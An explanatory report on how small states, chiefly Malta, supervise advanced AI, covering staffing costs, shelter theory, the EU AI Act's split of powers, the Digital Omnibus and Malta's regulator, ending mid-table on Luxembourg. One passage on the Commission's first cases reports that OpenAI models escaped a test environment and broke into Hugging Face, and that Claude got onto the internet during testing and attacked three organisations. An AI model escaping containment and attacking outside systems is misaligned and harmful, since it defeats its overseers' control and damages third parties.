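# How small states build capacity to supervise advanced AI

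## What does supervising advanced AI involve, and why is size a problem?

Supervising AI means gathering information about it, testing it, judging whether it meets the rules, and correcting or punishing breaches. Governments already do this for banks, medicines and aircraft. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, but people use them nearly everywhere. So for most governments, the models they want to supervise are built abroad. The companies are also far richer and better staffed than any office a small state could set up.

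Malta's lead AI regulator, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, had 44 employees, about 16 of them (36%) in technical or specialised roles, according to its *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025. Those 16 do not all work on AI, because the Authority also handles cybersecurity certification, data sharing, blockchain, quantum technology, a digital identity wallet and digital skills. By comparison, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a summary of the company's filing for a share sale.

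The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody expects a regulator to match a developer's spending. But a regulator does need to understand the models it supervises, just as an aviation inspector needs to understand an airliner without having the money to build one. It is far from obvious that 16 people with this many other duties can understand one of the leading AI models, let alone several at once.

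A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An *AI system* is a product or service that uses an AI model, such as a bank's loan-screening tool that runs on the model Claude. National regulators mostly deal with systems, because those are what local firms sell and use. But many of the hardest questions are about the underlying model, and a regulator who has seen only the loan-screening tool may be unable to answer them.

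Researchers have no agreed population cutoff for a "small" state. Jugl's *Country Size and Public Administration* lists cutoffs of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 million people from earlier research, and notes that many of the scholars who set them admit they are arbitrary. Randma-Liiv's *Small States and Bureaucracy* (2002) sets the cutoff at 2 million but points out that economists and political scientists sometimes go up to 20 million. For AI supervision, a workable definition is a state of roughly six million people or fewer whose administration has few specialists for each task. This includes Singapore, which is above all of Jugl's cutoffs, but findings about tiny civil services apply to it much less than to Malta or Luxembourg.

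### The five tasks

Supervision divides into making rules, obtaining information, testing, enforcing, and responding to incidents.

Making rules takes lawyers and policy staff who know the technology well enough to write definitions that will still make sense in two years. It takes almost no equipment. The legal power required is either the power to legislate or a formal part in legislation made elsewhere, which for an EU member mostly means Brussels. The volume of work alone is a burden. By its own count, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority gave over 700 positions on policy documents and legal instruments in 2025, across all its subjects, or nearly three for every working day.

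The developer knows how it trained the model, what its own tests found and what has gone wrong since release, while the supervisor starts with only what the developer chose to publish. To get the rest, the supervisor needs engineers who know which documents to ask for and can recognise an evasive answer, and secure systems to hold trade secrets. Because it would otherwise depend on the developer's goodwill, it also needs a legal power to demand documents, with a penalty for refusing or misleading. That power must also cover companies whose staff and servers are abroad.

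Testing requires the most skill and equipment. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Running a serious one requires machine-learning engineers, experts in the relevant danger (such as computer intrusion or biology), a lot of computing power and a secure place to work. Anyone can test the public version of a model, but testing it before release or with its safeguards switched off requires the developer's consent or a law that compels access. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, which are publicly backed bodies that study and test advanced AI, usually without the power to penalize anyone.

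To enforce a rule, a regulator needs investigators and litigators more than programmers, and it needs them for years, because a large company will contest a large fine. It also needs the power to order corrections, take a product off the market and impose fines, and a way to collect those fines from a firm that may own nothing in the country. Its case files matter as much as its powers, because its decisions have to hold up in court.

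Incidents require different preparation. When a model leaks data or helps someone break into a hospital network, the supervisor needs a person on call, a contact inside the company who will answer, secure channels to the police and the cybersecurity agency, and the power to demand a prompt report or suspend a service. Much of this depends on knowing whom to call, which small states tend to be good at.

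### The fixed-cost problem

Smaller countries have less of some of this work to do. A state with fewer hospitals, for example, has fewer hospital AI systems to inspect and fewer complaints to answer. But finding out what a frontier model can do takes as many people and computers in Malta as in Germany, because the model is the same in both countries.

The yearly cost of understanding the model, *F*, does not grow with population, but other supervision costs do. If those other costs are *v* per resident, a state with *N* residents pays *F/N + v* per resident, which is higher when the population is smaller. For illustration, a modest team of twenty specialists at €100,000 each would make *F* €2 million a year. That is about 2.4 cents per resident in Germany, 33 cents in Singapore and €3.50 in Malta.

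All government is somewhat like this. Gehlbach (2008) explained in *What Is a Big Bureaucracy?* that states need administrative labour to produce public goods, and that public goods have economies of scale. *State Power and the Power Law*, a post on the political economy blog Broadstreet, gives the example of central bankers. Iceland and China each need one, so Iceland has about 4,000 times as many per head. The difference is smaller for most offices. Across 124 countries, a population 1% larger was associated with a central bureaucracy about 0.8% larger, or about 0.75% after controlling for continent.

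Bossaert's *How size matters* (2019) gives populations of 602,005 for Luxembourg and 82.85 million for Germany in 2018, a ratio of about 138. If bureaucracies grow with the three-quarter power of population, Luxembourg should have about 3.4 times as many officials per resident as Germany for ordinary government, and about a fortieth as many in total. A task whose size does not depend on population would need the same number of officials in both countries, or about 138 times as many per resident in Luxembourg. The blog post also shows that the relevant scale depends on what officials govern. Russian forestry offices, for example, grow with the area of forest. The staff needed to supervise frontier models would likewise depend on the number of models, which is the same for Luxembourg as for Germany.

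Broader evidence on size and the cost of government mostly supports the same conclusion. Alesina and Wacziarg (1997), in *Openness, Country Size and the Government*, found that smaller countries have larger public sectors relative to their economies. Damijan, Damijan and Parcero (2024), in *Is there a size premium for nations?*, used data on 200 countries over 50 years and concluded that small ones seem to pay more per head for essential public goods, and to get less for the money in health and education. By contrast, Ram (2009), in *Openness, country size, and government size*, used 41 years of data for over 150 countries and found that the link between country size and government size largely disappeared after controlling for fixed differences between countries. But that method mainly compares each country with its own past, and populations change slowly, so the result is weak evidence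 about the gap between a small country like Malta and a large one like Germany.

Damijan and colleagues also found that small states are richer on average, and their governments could easily afford €3.50 per resident. Finding twenty qualified people is probably harder than paying for them. The hypothetical team would be larger than the entire technical and specialised staff of Malta's regulator.

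### What small administrations are like

Luxembourg had 28,875 civil servants when Bossaert wrote, not many more than the German state of Saarland, but as an EU member it must apply the same EU law as Germany. It manages by giving each official several jobs. Bossaert says that a single EU directive usually occupies more than one official in France or Germany, while in Luxembourg one official works on it alone while also handling two or three others. She adds that officials cannot treat many subjects in the same depth, and that the government occasionally decides not to deal with a subject at all.

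Randma-Liiv observed that when a country has only one or two experts in a field, nobody local can judge their work, so some get away with poor performance. There may also be nobody who can write a proper job description before they arrive. Whole units can flourish or fail when one person changes jobs, and short hierarchies offer few promotions, so able people leave for bigger organisations. If a ministry had only one engineer who could read an AI developer's safety report, nobody else there could tell whether she had read it well, and other employers would be trying to hire her.

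Close personal ties are another problem. *How does population size influence administrative performance?* (Jugl, Veenendaal and colleagues, 2024) drew on 71 interviews in Malta, Samoa and Suriname, three small democracies with little else in common. It found that close ties encouraged patronage and weakened rule-based decision-making. This contradicted the common assumption the study was designed to test, that smallness makes government more open and responsive. One Maltese minister said a colleague might ring up because an authority was about to remove two parking spaces from a road where eight families voted for him.

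How far this applies to frontier AI is debatable. The Maltese interviews date from 2017 and concern the civil service in general. A developer in San Francisco has no family ties or vote in Malta. The danger seems greater with local firms that build on foreign models, and where roles are combined, which Bossaert describes as a source of conflicts of interest. Malta's AI regulator, for example, also helps to attract technology investment.

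Close ties between officials also have advantages. Luxembourg's ministries have 60 to 90 people on average, and according to Bossaert, their senior officials can settle things quickly because they often know each other and know who does what elsewhere in government. Bossaert is an adviser in the civil service ministry and relies partly on her own experience, but Randma-Liiv reports similar observations from other small states. Randma-Liiv also notes a drawback: people who settle things in conversation may not write down what they decided or why. Missing records hardly matter in an emergency, but they could cause the government to lose a court case against a company with a large legal department.

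The most encouraging evidence comes from crises. Sarapuu and Jugl (2024), in *Public administration and crisis governance in small states*, introduce a study of the Faroe Islands, which built up Covid testing fast by converting laboratories that tested salmon for a virus, and avoided deaths from the disease for almost a year. Randma-Liiv and Sarapuu (2025), in *Small states as poster children of robust governance?*, go further and argue that versatile staff, informal cooperation and high social trust make small states inherently good at handling turbulence. This is a serious reply to the pessimists, and one of them wrote the 2002 study of small states' difficulties. The argument may well be right about incident response, but it helps less with testing AI, because the Faroese had salmon laboratories to convert and a state without an AI laboratory has nothing comparable. Sarapuu and Jugl also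 warn that improvised solutions may not last once the same people are needed for the next crisis.

In Jugl's statistical analysis of countries around the world, medium-sized states perform best, all else being equal. They have enough people to specialise, but not so many that coordination breaks down. Malta is smaller than these states, but the result suggests that a small state would not need to match the United States. A few more specialists, or reliable access to someone else's, might help a lot.

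### Shelter

Shelter theory is about how small states gain access to capacity that others have. Bailes, Thayer and Thorhallsson (2016), in *Alliance theory and alliance 'shelter'*, argued that ordinary theories of alliances miss what small states want from their partners. They described shelter as the diplomatic, economic, societal and political alignment of structurally weak states, and developed the idea to explain the choices of Western small states such as Iceland. Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018), in *The Theory of Shelter*, set out three kinds of shelter. Political shelter is military and diplomatic backing, and includes the protection of international rules. Economic shelter covers loans, investment, a common currency or a common market. Societal shelter is the inflow of people and ideas that a small society cannot produce alone. Any of these can lower the risk of a crisis, bring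 help during one, or speed the recovery. Their example is the 2008 financial crisis, when Ireland, which was in the EU and the euro, got help faster than Iceland, which was in neither.

The scheme fits AI supervision fairly well. EU law, and a European Commission that can act against a developer on behalf of all members, would provide political shelter. Malta's regulator runs a digital innovation hub half-funded by the EU and hosts a link to Europe's supercomputing network, which is economic shelter. Luxembourg imports knowledge by sending officials abroad for specialised courses and staffing its university largely with foreigners.

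Shelter has drawbacks, as Thorhallsson and Steinsson acknowledge. The provider may attach conditions or narrow the small state's choices, and membership of international bodies takes up the time of officials, who are already scarce. Jugl notes that Luxembourg cannot send people to every EU meeting, and that its senior officials sometimes hand their role, and even their voting rights, to Belgians. Less visibly, the provider also decides what to examine, and one that tests a model in English and French has no particular reason to test it in Maltese.

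*Small states shelter diplomacy* calls shelter theory promising but underdeveloped and short of empirical tests. The theory is also circular, because Thorhallsson and Steinsson count a relationship as shelter only if the small state gains more than it loses. It therefore cannot show that relying on larger partners benefits small states. For AI supervision, that has to be checked case by case, by looking at whether a small state gets information, tests or enforcement that it could not have had alone.

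Malta, Luxembourg and Estonia can rely on the EU, while Singapore has to arrange its partnerships one at a time. In Malta, regulations published by the Parliament of Malta (2025) designate the Malta Digital Innovation Authority as market surveillance authority, which means it checks AI systems on the market. The last column of the table below lists the body each government has chosen to lead on AI.

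| State | Population (rounded) | EU member | Lead AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 0.57 million | Yes | Malta Digital Innovation Authority |
| Luxembourg | 0.68 million | Yes | National Commission for Data Protection |
| Estonia | 1.4 million | Yes | Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority |
| Singapore | 6.1 million | No | Infocomm Media Development Authority |

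## What can an EU member state legally do about a foreign frontier model?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, largely determines what Malta, Luxembourg and Estonia can legally do about a foreign frontier model. It splits enforcement of its rules for AI models and AI systems between the European Commission and the member states. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls this a hybrid model of enforcement. Roughly, the Commission supervises the models, and national authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build on them. So Malta has almost no direct power over a model like Claude, but quite a lot over a Maltese company that builds a product with it.

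Under the Act, a *general-purpose AI model* is one that can do many different tasks and fit into many products. All frontier models qualify. The most capable ones also carry *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and their developers have extra duties to assess and reduce it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including biological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control. A *provider* is a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

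Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the law covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if they are based in the US or elsewhere outside the EU. According to The Next Web, providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, which gives regulators someone to contact. It is less clear whether the Act covers a developer that sells its model only outside the EU, but artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the Act, suggests that it might if another company then builds the model into a product.

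### Power over the model

The European Commission has "exclusive" powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models and must give the work to its AI Office, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 88*. The Commission's main tools are in four articles of the consolidated text that it publishes online.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if a systemic risk needs investigating, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, using remote access and even the source code. The Commission can then request under Article 93 that the provider reduce the risk, restrict the model, or take it off the market. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

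A provider that ignores a request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to show the provider its preliminary findings, give it a chance to reply, and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

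The Malta Digital Innovation Authority has none of these powers. It cannot make a developer hand over a model's internal test results or order the model itself off the Maltese market. But Article 88 lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary and proportionate to help with the authority's own tasks.

A member state also has some influence through two advisory bodies. One is the AI Board, where each member state has one representative, so Malta has as many seats as Germany. The AI Office must consult the Board before it tests a model but does not need its agreement. The other is the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which can prompt an evaluation. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists one member each from Malta, Estonia and Luxembourg, and no country may have more than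 three. The experts serve in a personal capacity, so a Maltese official can pass worrying evidence to the panel but cannot tell its Maltese member how to act on it.

### What the Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records a provisional deal between Parliament and the member states in May 2026, and final adoption in June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the Commission could start enforcing the rules on models.

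Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the rules for *high-risk* AI systems the most consequential amendment. These are systems whose mistakes can badly hurt people, such as those used for hiring, lending or border control, and their providers have to meet demanding rules on data, documentation and human oversight. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the rules were delayed because the standards and support that companies need were not ready.

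The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. The duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. As a result, the Commission can already enforce its share of the Act, while national authorities must wait until the end of 2027 to enforce most of theirs. Until then, they can enforce the Act's bans, such as the one on AI that manipulates people in harmful ways, and its transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine.

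The rules will apply to high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that a company releases next spring and never redesigns could stay exempt permanently, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Products built on frontier models change so often that few of them will probably stay exempt for long, but lawyers will dispute which changes count as significant.

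The Omnibus also moved power to Brussels. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* reproduces the old wording, which gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" a system when the same provider had developed both the system and its model. That wording did not clearly exclude national authorities, though an explanatory passage in the original Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, said that supervision should take place at EU level to avoid overlap.

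The new wording in the European Commission's *Article 75* makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems. It also covers cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same group, and any AI system that is, or is part of, one of the very large online platforms or search engines that the EU regulates separately, even if the platform licensed the model from someone else. National authorities remain responsible for some systems, including AI in products with their own safety rules, AI for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

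Frontier developers sell many products themselves. A Maltese user who opens a developer's own chatbot, or has its agent handle her email, is using a system that the Maltese regulator no longer supervises.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* sets out the AI Office's new investigative powers over these systems. The Office can demand information, order a company to provide access to a system and explain it, and enter the company's premises in the EU. It can recover its costs from a company that broke the rules. National authorities can gather facts in their own territory on the Office's behalf, and they must help, with the police if necessary, when a company obstructs an inspection.

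### What national authorities keep

National authorities still supervise most systems whose provider did not develop the underlying model, including nearly everything that small local firms build. They can also act against foreign firms. Malta, for example, can act against an American start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model and sells it there.

Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets the provider used to train and test it. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have exhausted other ways of checking, or found them insufficient. The EU's general market surveillance law, which the Act extends to AI, also lets them obtain a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. If a type of high-risk system seems to pose a serious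 risk in two or more member states, their authorities can propose a joint investigation, coordinated by the AI Office.

If a national authority has good reason to think that an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, *Article 79* of the EU AI Act requires it to evaluate the system. An authority that finds a breach orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can ban the system from its national market and notify the Commission and the other member states. The ban counts as justified if none of them objects within three months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice, and the other member states must then take appropriate measures of their own.

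A small state's strongest power is to start a process that could remove a product from the whole EU market. A regulator in Valletta could do this if its case were sound enough to withstand scrutiny from larger member states. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, an authority can even order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

National authorities have more difficulty when the problem is in the model. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to get that information, but only after making "all appropriate efforts" of its own. The AI Office decides which information is relevant and has 30 days to supply it. This procedure covers only high-risk systems. For other systems, such as a shopping assistant, the authority would have to rely on its general right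 to ask the Commission for help, and the Commission has no deadline to respond.

The table combines the maximum fines in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* with the division of responsibilities above.

| Breach | Maximum fine, whichever is higher | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited AI practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Whoever supervises the system |
| Breaking most other rules on AI systems | €15 million or 3% | Whoever supervises the system |
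| Giving authorities false or incomplete information about a system | €7.5 million or 1% | Whoever supervises the system |
| Breaking the rules on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | The Commission |

Small and medium-sized companies pay at most the *lower* of the two amounts for breaches involving AI systems. A Maltese firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €60,000 for breaking the high-risk rules, while a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion for breaking the rules on models.

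### An example: a hiring agent in Malta

Suppose that in 2028 Maltese employers have started using a hiring agent, built on an American model, that interviews applicants by chat, ranks them and rejects most of them. The agent gives lower scores to people who write English the way Maltese speakers do, and several hundred qualified people have lost out on jobs as a result. The Act lists hiring as a high-risk use.

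First, suppose the American developer supplies the agent itself.

1. A rejected applicant complains to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority. The Authority cannot take action against the developer, because the same company made the model and the agent, and hiring is not one of the exceptions. (The applicant could also have complained directly to the AI Office, which has an online form.)
2. The Authority sends the AI Office a request through Malta's official point of contact. It has to name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules it thinks the company broke, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion.
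3. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it has to say whether it will use its powers, or explain why not.
4. If it goes ahead, it can demand information, examine the agent and inspect the developer's European offices. It may ask the Maltese Authority to collect evidence from employers in Malta. If the fault lies in the model and the developer has broken the rules on models, the AI Office can deal with that too.
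5. The AI Office can order changes, impose fines or pull the agent from the market. It must notify the Authority before it bans the agent in Malta.

Malta still has some power in the meantime, because the AI Office's exclusive role covers deployers only if they are part of the developer's group. The Authority can therefore check whether Maltese employers supervised the agent properly, and Article 99 puts a deployer's failures in the 3% tier. Determined enforcement could make the agent unattractive in Malta without any action against the developer.

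If the discrimination counts as a serious incident, the developer must report it to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the developer or its EU representative is based. If the representative is in Dublin, the AI Office must tell the Irish authority about harm to people in Malta, but the rule does not mention telling the Maltese authority. For other high-risk systems, the provider reports to the country where the incident happened.

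Now suppose a Maltese firm built the agent and only licensed the American model.

1. The Maltese firm is the provider, so the Authority can act at once. It demands the firm's documents and data, and tests the agent with applications that differ only in their style of English.
2. If it finds a breach, it gives the firm up to 15 working days to fix or withdraw the agent. If the firm fails, the Authority bans the agent in Malta and notifies the rest of the EU.
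3. The firm may reply that it has done nothing wrong and that the model is biased. The Authority asks the developer for information, and the developer may refuse, because the Authority has no power over the model.
4. The Authority asks the AI Office, which has 30 days to provide what it thinks is relevant.
5. If the developer seems to have broken its own duties, the Authority can ask the Commission to step in. So can the Maltese firm, through a European Commission *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

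The Authority can act much faster here, but it may penalise the wrong company. It can punish a small firm within weeks for a flaw that the firm did not create and cannot repair, while only the European Commission supervises the company that could repair it. The firm bears some responsibility, since it chose the model and should have tested it on Maltese applicants, but the pressure will tend to fall on whichever company the Authority can reach.

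In December 2026, neither the Authority nor the AI Office could have enforced the high-risk rules in either scenario. Each would have needed to find a prohibited practice or a failure to tell applicants they were talking to AI. The applicants might do better under data protection or employment law.

### The Commission's first cases

The AI Office prefers to start with technical talks with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the "first tool of choice". The office reserves formal powers for when the talks do not work.

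The Commission used its formal powers soon after they took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission was already in talks with both companies before its powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (31 July). By early September it had sent its first formal requests for information to selected developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes that the Commission did not name these developers and skipped some with which it had recently been in close dialogue.

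More details of the requests emerged in October. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, as saying that they concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to the Euronews reporting that Constantin summarises, OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

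On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, a Commission spokesperson had said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after the Commission's powers began, there was no public sign that it had fined a developer or restricted a model.

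The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the law covers models that escape a test environment. Some lawyers think it does not, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

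For an unreleased model, the lawyers seem to have the better reading of the text. The Act makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but it uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, which does not fit an accidental break-in well. The Commission's case looks stronger if the model was already on sale when the company tested it, because the exemption covers only work before release. The Commission can also point out that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Act must cover some activity before release.

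If the lawyers are right, neither Malta nor the EU could use the AI Act against an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory in California and disabled a Maltese hospital. Laws against computer intrusion would still apply, but they usually require intent, and a Maltese prosecutor would struggle to show that the company intended its model to escape.

### Does central enforcement help small states?

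The main argument for supervising these models at EU level is cost. A team of twenty specialists would cost each Maltese resident €3.50 a year if Malta paid for it alone, but less than half a cent per resident if the whole EU shared it. Twenty-seven separate teams would also spend much of their time finding out the same things.

A small state also has less leverage over a developer than the EU does. A developer that dislikes a Maltese order can leave Malta and lose half a million potential customers, while leaving the EU would mean losing about 450 million. Foreign governments may also apply pressure. After Brussels fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. Luxembourg or Estonia would probably not want to face such a threat alone.

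The argument against this arrangement is that a small state now depends on the priorities of an office it does not control. Malta is entitled to an answer within four months, but not to an investigation. If the Commission is lenient with an American company to protect a trade deal, Malta cannot take over the case. The AI Office also has limited staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety, covering every frontier developer for all 27 countries. That is only two and a half times the entire technical and specialised staff of Malta's regulator. The EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. Since August the Commission has been able to compel access, but it still needs staff with the expertise to use it.

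Dependence could also reinforce itself. A national authority has to submit a well-founded suspicion to get the AI Office to act, and forming one takes some expertise. An authority that never examines frontier models may lose the ability to notice when something is wrong with them. The new rules partly address this by letting the AI Office appoint experts from national authorities to help with its monitoring, if those authorities agree. Malta would find it hard to spare one of its 16 specialists, but that person might come back knowing far more than they could have learned at home.

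On balance, the arrangement looks like it benefits the smallest states, because they gave up a power they could rarely have used, while France or Germany lost more. The risk for Malta is that Brussels will be slow or timid, and Malta can do little about that.

The Act requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has enough powers and resources. By August 2029 the Commission must also assess whether the EU needs a separate agency to fix any shortcomings in enforcement. A sufficiently independent agency could take over the decision to investigate an American developer from the Commission, which also negotiates tariffs with Washington.

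## How do Malta, Luxembourg and Estonia staff, fund and coordinate AI oversight?

The AI Act lets each member state choose who enforces its share of the rules. Each state needs a market surveillance authority, a notifying authority to approve and monitor the organisations that certify high-risk systems, and a single point of contact for the public and the rest of the EU. A state can give these roles to one body or divide them among several. Malta gave almost all the work to one authority, while Luxembourg plans to divide market surveillance among eight. Estonia had not passed an implementing law by February 2026.

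Article 70 of the Act also requires authorities to have adequate money, equipment and staff, including enough permanently available people who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks in depth. Every two years, each member state must tell the European Commission what money and staff its authorities have and whether they are adequate. The first reports were due in August 2025. The Commission passes them to the AI Board, which can make recommendations, but Article 70 does not require anyone to publish the reports. Outsiders mostly have to rely on annual reports and budget papers instead.

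Most of the published figures are either requests for posts or staff totals for a whole organisation, so they don't show how many people supervise AI. A regulator can request a post that the government never funds, or get the money and find nobody to hire. It can also hire an AI specialist who spends most of the week on other work.

### Malta: one main authority

Malta was the first EU country to publish national legislation fully implementing the AI Act, according to the 2025 annual report of the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA). Legal Notice 226 of 2025 made the MDIA the lead regulator, the single point of contact, a notifying authority and the market surveillance authority for most AI systems. Legal Notice 227 made the Information and Data Protection Commissioner responsible for overseeing AI used in law enforcement, migration and justice. Legal notices are secondary legislation,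 so Malta did not need parliament to pass a new act, which probably explains much of its speed.

The MDIA had 44 employees in 2025, up 37.5% from 32 a year earlier, but many of the 12 additional staff probably do not supervise AI. In January 2025 the MDIA absorbed the eSkills Malta Foundation, which runs digital skills programmes. It was also hiring people to build Malta's digital identity wallet, an app that will let people prove who they are online, and expanding the team at its innovation hub. The annual report does not break down the increase or give the number of staff who supervise AI.

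Besides its 16 technical or specialised staff, the MDIA had about 19 people in middle or senior management. Its organisation chart shows more than two dozen functions for 44 people, which suggests that some of those managers have very small teams and do much of the specialist work themselves. If so, the figure of 16 slightly understates the MDIA's expertise. The MDIA also hosted 36 interns and summer students during the year. They may become useful recruits, but supervising them takes staff time.

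Under the AI Act, the few specialists at the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) have to cover products as varied as a bank's credit-scoring tool, a hospital's diagnostic software and a retailer's chatbot. The MDIA also expects to become the market surveillance authority under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices. That role would add work that has little to do with AI.

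The MDIA's budget is even harder to interpret than its staff numbers. The agency put €2.5 million into AI in 2025, or about €4.40 per resident, but little of this appears to be for supervision. The report's chart of spending on AI and connected devices has categories for funding schemes, events, professional fees, information services and "other", but none for staff or inspections. Across all the MDIA's duties, staff took 59% of recurrent spending.

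Malta has less to coordinate because it concentrates the work, but the MDIA still needs other regulators' knowledge of banking, medicine and policing. It signed eight cooperation agreements in 2025. The one closest to AI supervision was with Cyprus's Digital Security Authority, and covers information exchange, AI literacy and regulatory sandboxes. The agreement with the Maltese police covers joint television slots, the identity wallet and digital skills training. None of the eight was with the financial regulator or the data protection commissioner, who supervises the AI that the police use. The MDIA may have older agreements with both, and Malta is small enough that its officials can presumably call their counterparts directly.

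### Regulator and promoter

The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) commits in its *Strategic Plan 2026-2030* (2026) to balancing its "dual role as both regulator and driver of digital technology". Promoting technology takes up a lot of its time. In 2025 its innovation hub supported 57 start-ups, up from seven the year before, and opened a €1.5 million high-performance computer for companies, researchers and public bodies. The MDIA took Maltese firms to technology fairs in Berlin, London, Dubai and Lisbon. It also runs the national AI strategy, which aims to get more businesses and public services to use AI.

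A country of half a million people has a reasonable case for combining the jobs of regulator and promoter in one agency. An engineer who has helped a dozen start-ups with their models has seen many of the ways such models fail. A job that includes building things may also attract better candidates than pure inspection would. If Malta split the MDIA into a regulator and a promoter, it would have to divide 16 specialists between them, and both would struggle.

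An authority faces a conflict when it has to investigate a firm it has helped. Suppose the Maltese company behind a biased hiring agent had trained it on the MDIA's computer, after taking advice from the MDIA's help desk. An order to withdraw the agent would embarrass the regulator as well as the company. Article 70 requires authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias, but it does not stop them from promoting the industry they supervise.

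The strategic plan gives some idea of which job the MDIA will measure more carefully. It contains 65 measures, each with an indicator of success, and six of them concern regulation. For enforcement, the indicator is that the MDIA carries out an audit programme and reviews its procedures once a year. The plan does not set a number of audits. The other regulatory indicators include:

- answering 90% of help-desk requests on time
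- holding four joint activities a year with other national authorities
- signing three agreements with other regulators by 2030
- publishing two guidelines by 2030.

The MDIA also aims to consider 90% of requests for redress on time, which is the closest the plan comes to a target for complaints. The plan has no targets for inspections, product tests, investigations or corrective orders. Its promotional targets include achieving at least 90% of the national AI strategy by 2030, raising the MDIA's scholarship budget every year and increasing engagement with its digital literacy campaigns by 10% a year. The plan also includes a target of at least one team-building session per office per year.

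When the MDIA issued the plan in February 2026, the rules for high-risk systems were due to start that August, so it had good reason to prepare for enforcement even if nobody knew how many cases to expect. It could count inspections, measure the time from complaint to decision, or report how often it tests a product rather than only reading the paperwork. Unlike these measures, a target for fines would be a bad idea because it could reward needless punishment.

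The MDIA could meet every target in its plan without finding a single unlawful AI system. It could still be an effective regulator, and its audit programme may turn out to be serious. But organisations with too few staff for their duties tend to put off work that their targets don't measure.

### Luxembourg: eight authorities

Luxembourg already had regulators for banks, insurers, broadcasting and utilities, and its government decided to give each of them the AI in its own field. It introduced bill 8476 in December 2024. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant mise en oeuvre de certaines dispositions du règlement* (2024), the parliament's edition of the bill, contains the draft law, the government's reasoning and an estimate of the costs. The government proposed these market surveillance authorities:

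| Authority | AI it would supervise |
|---|---|
| National Commission for Data Protection (CNPD) | Everything not assigned to another authority |
| Judicial control authority | AI used by courts and prosecutors in their judicial work |
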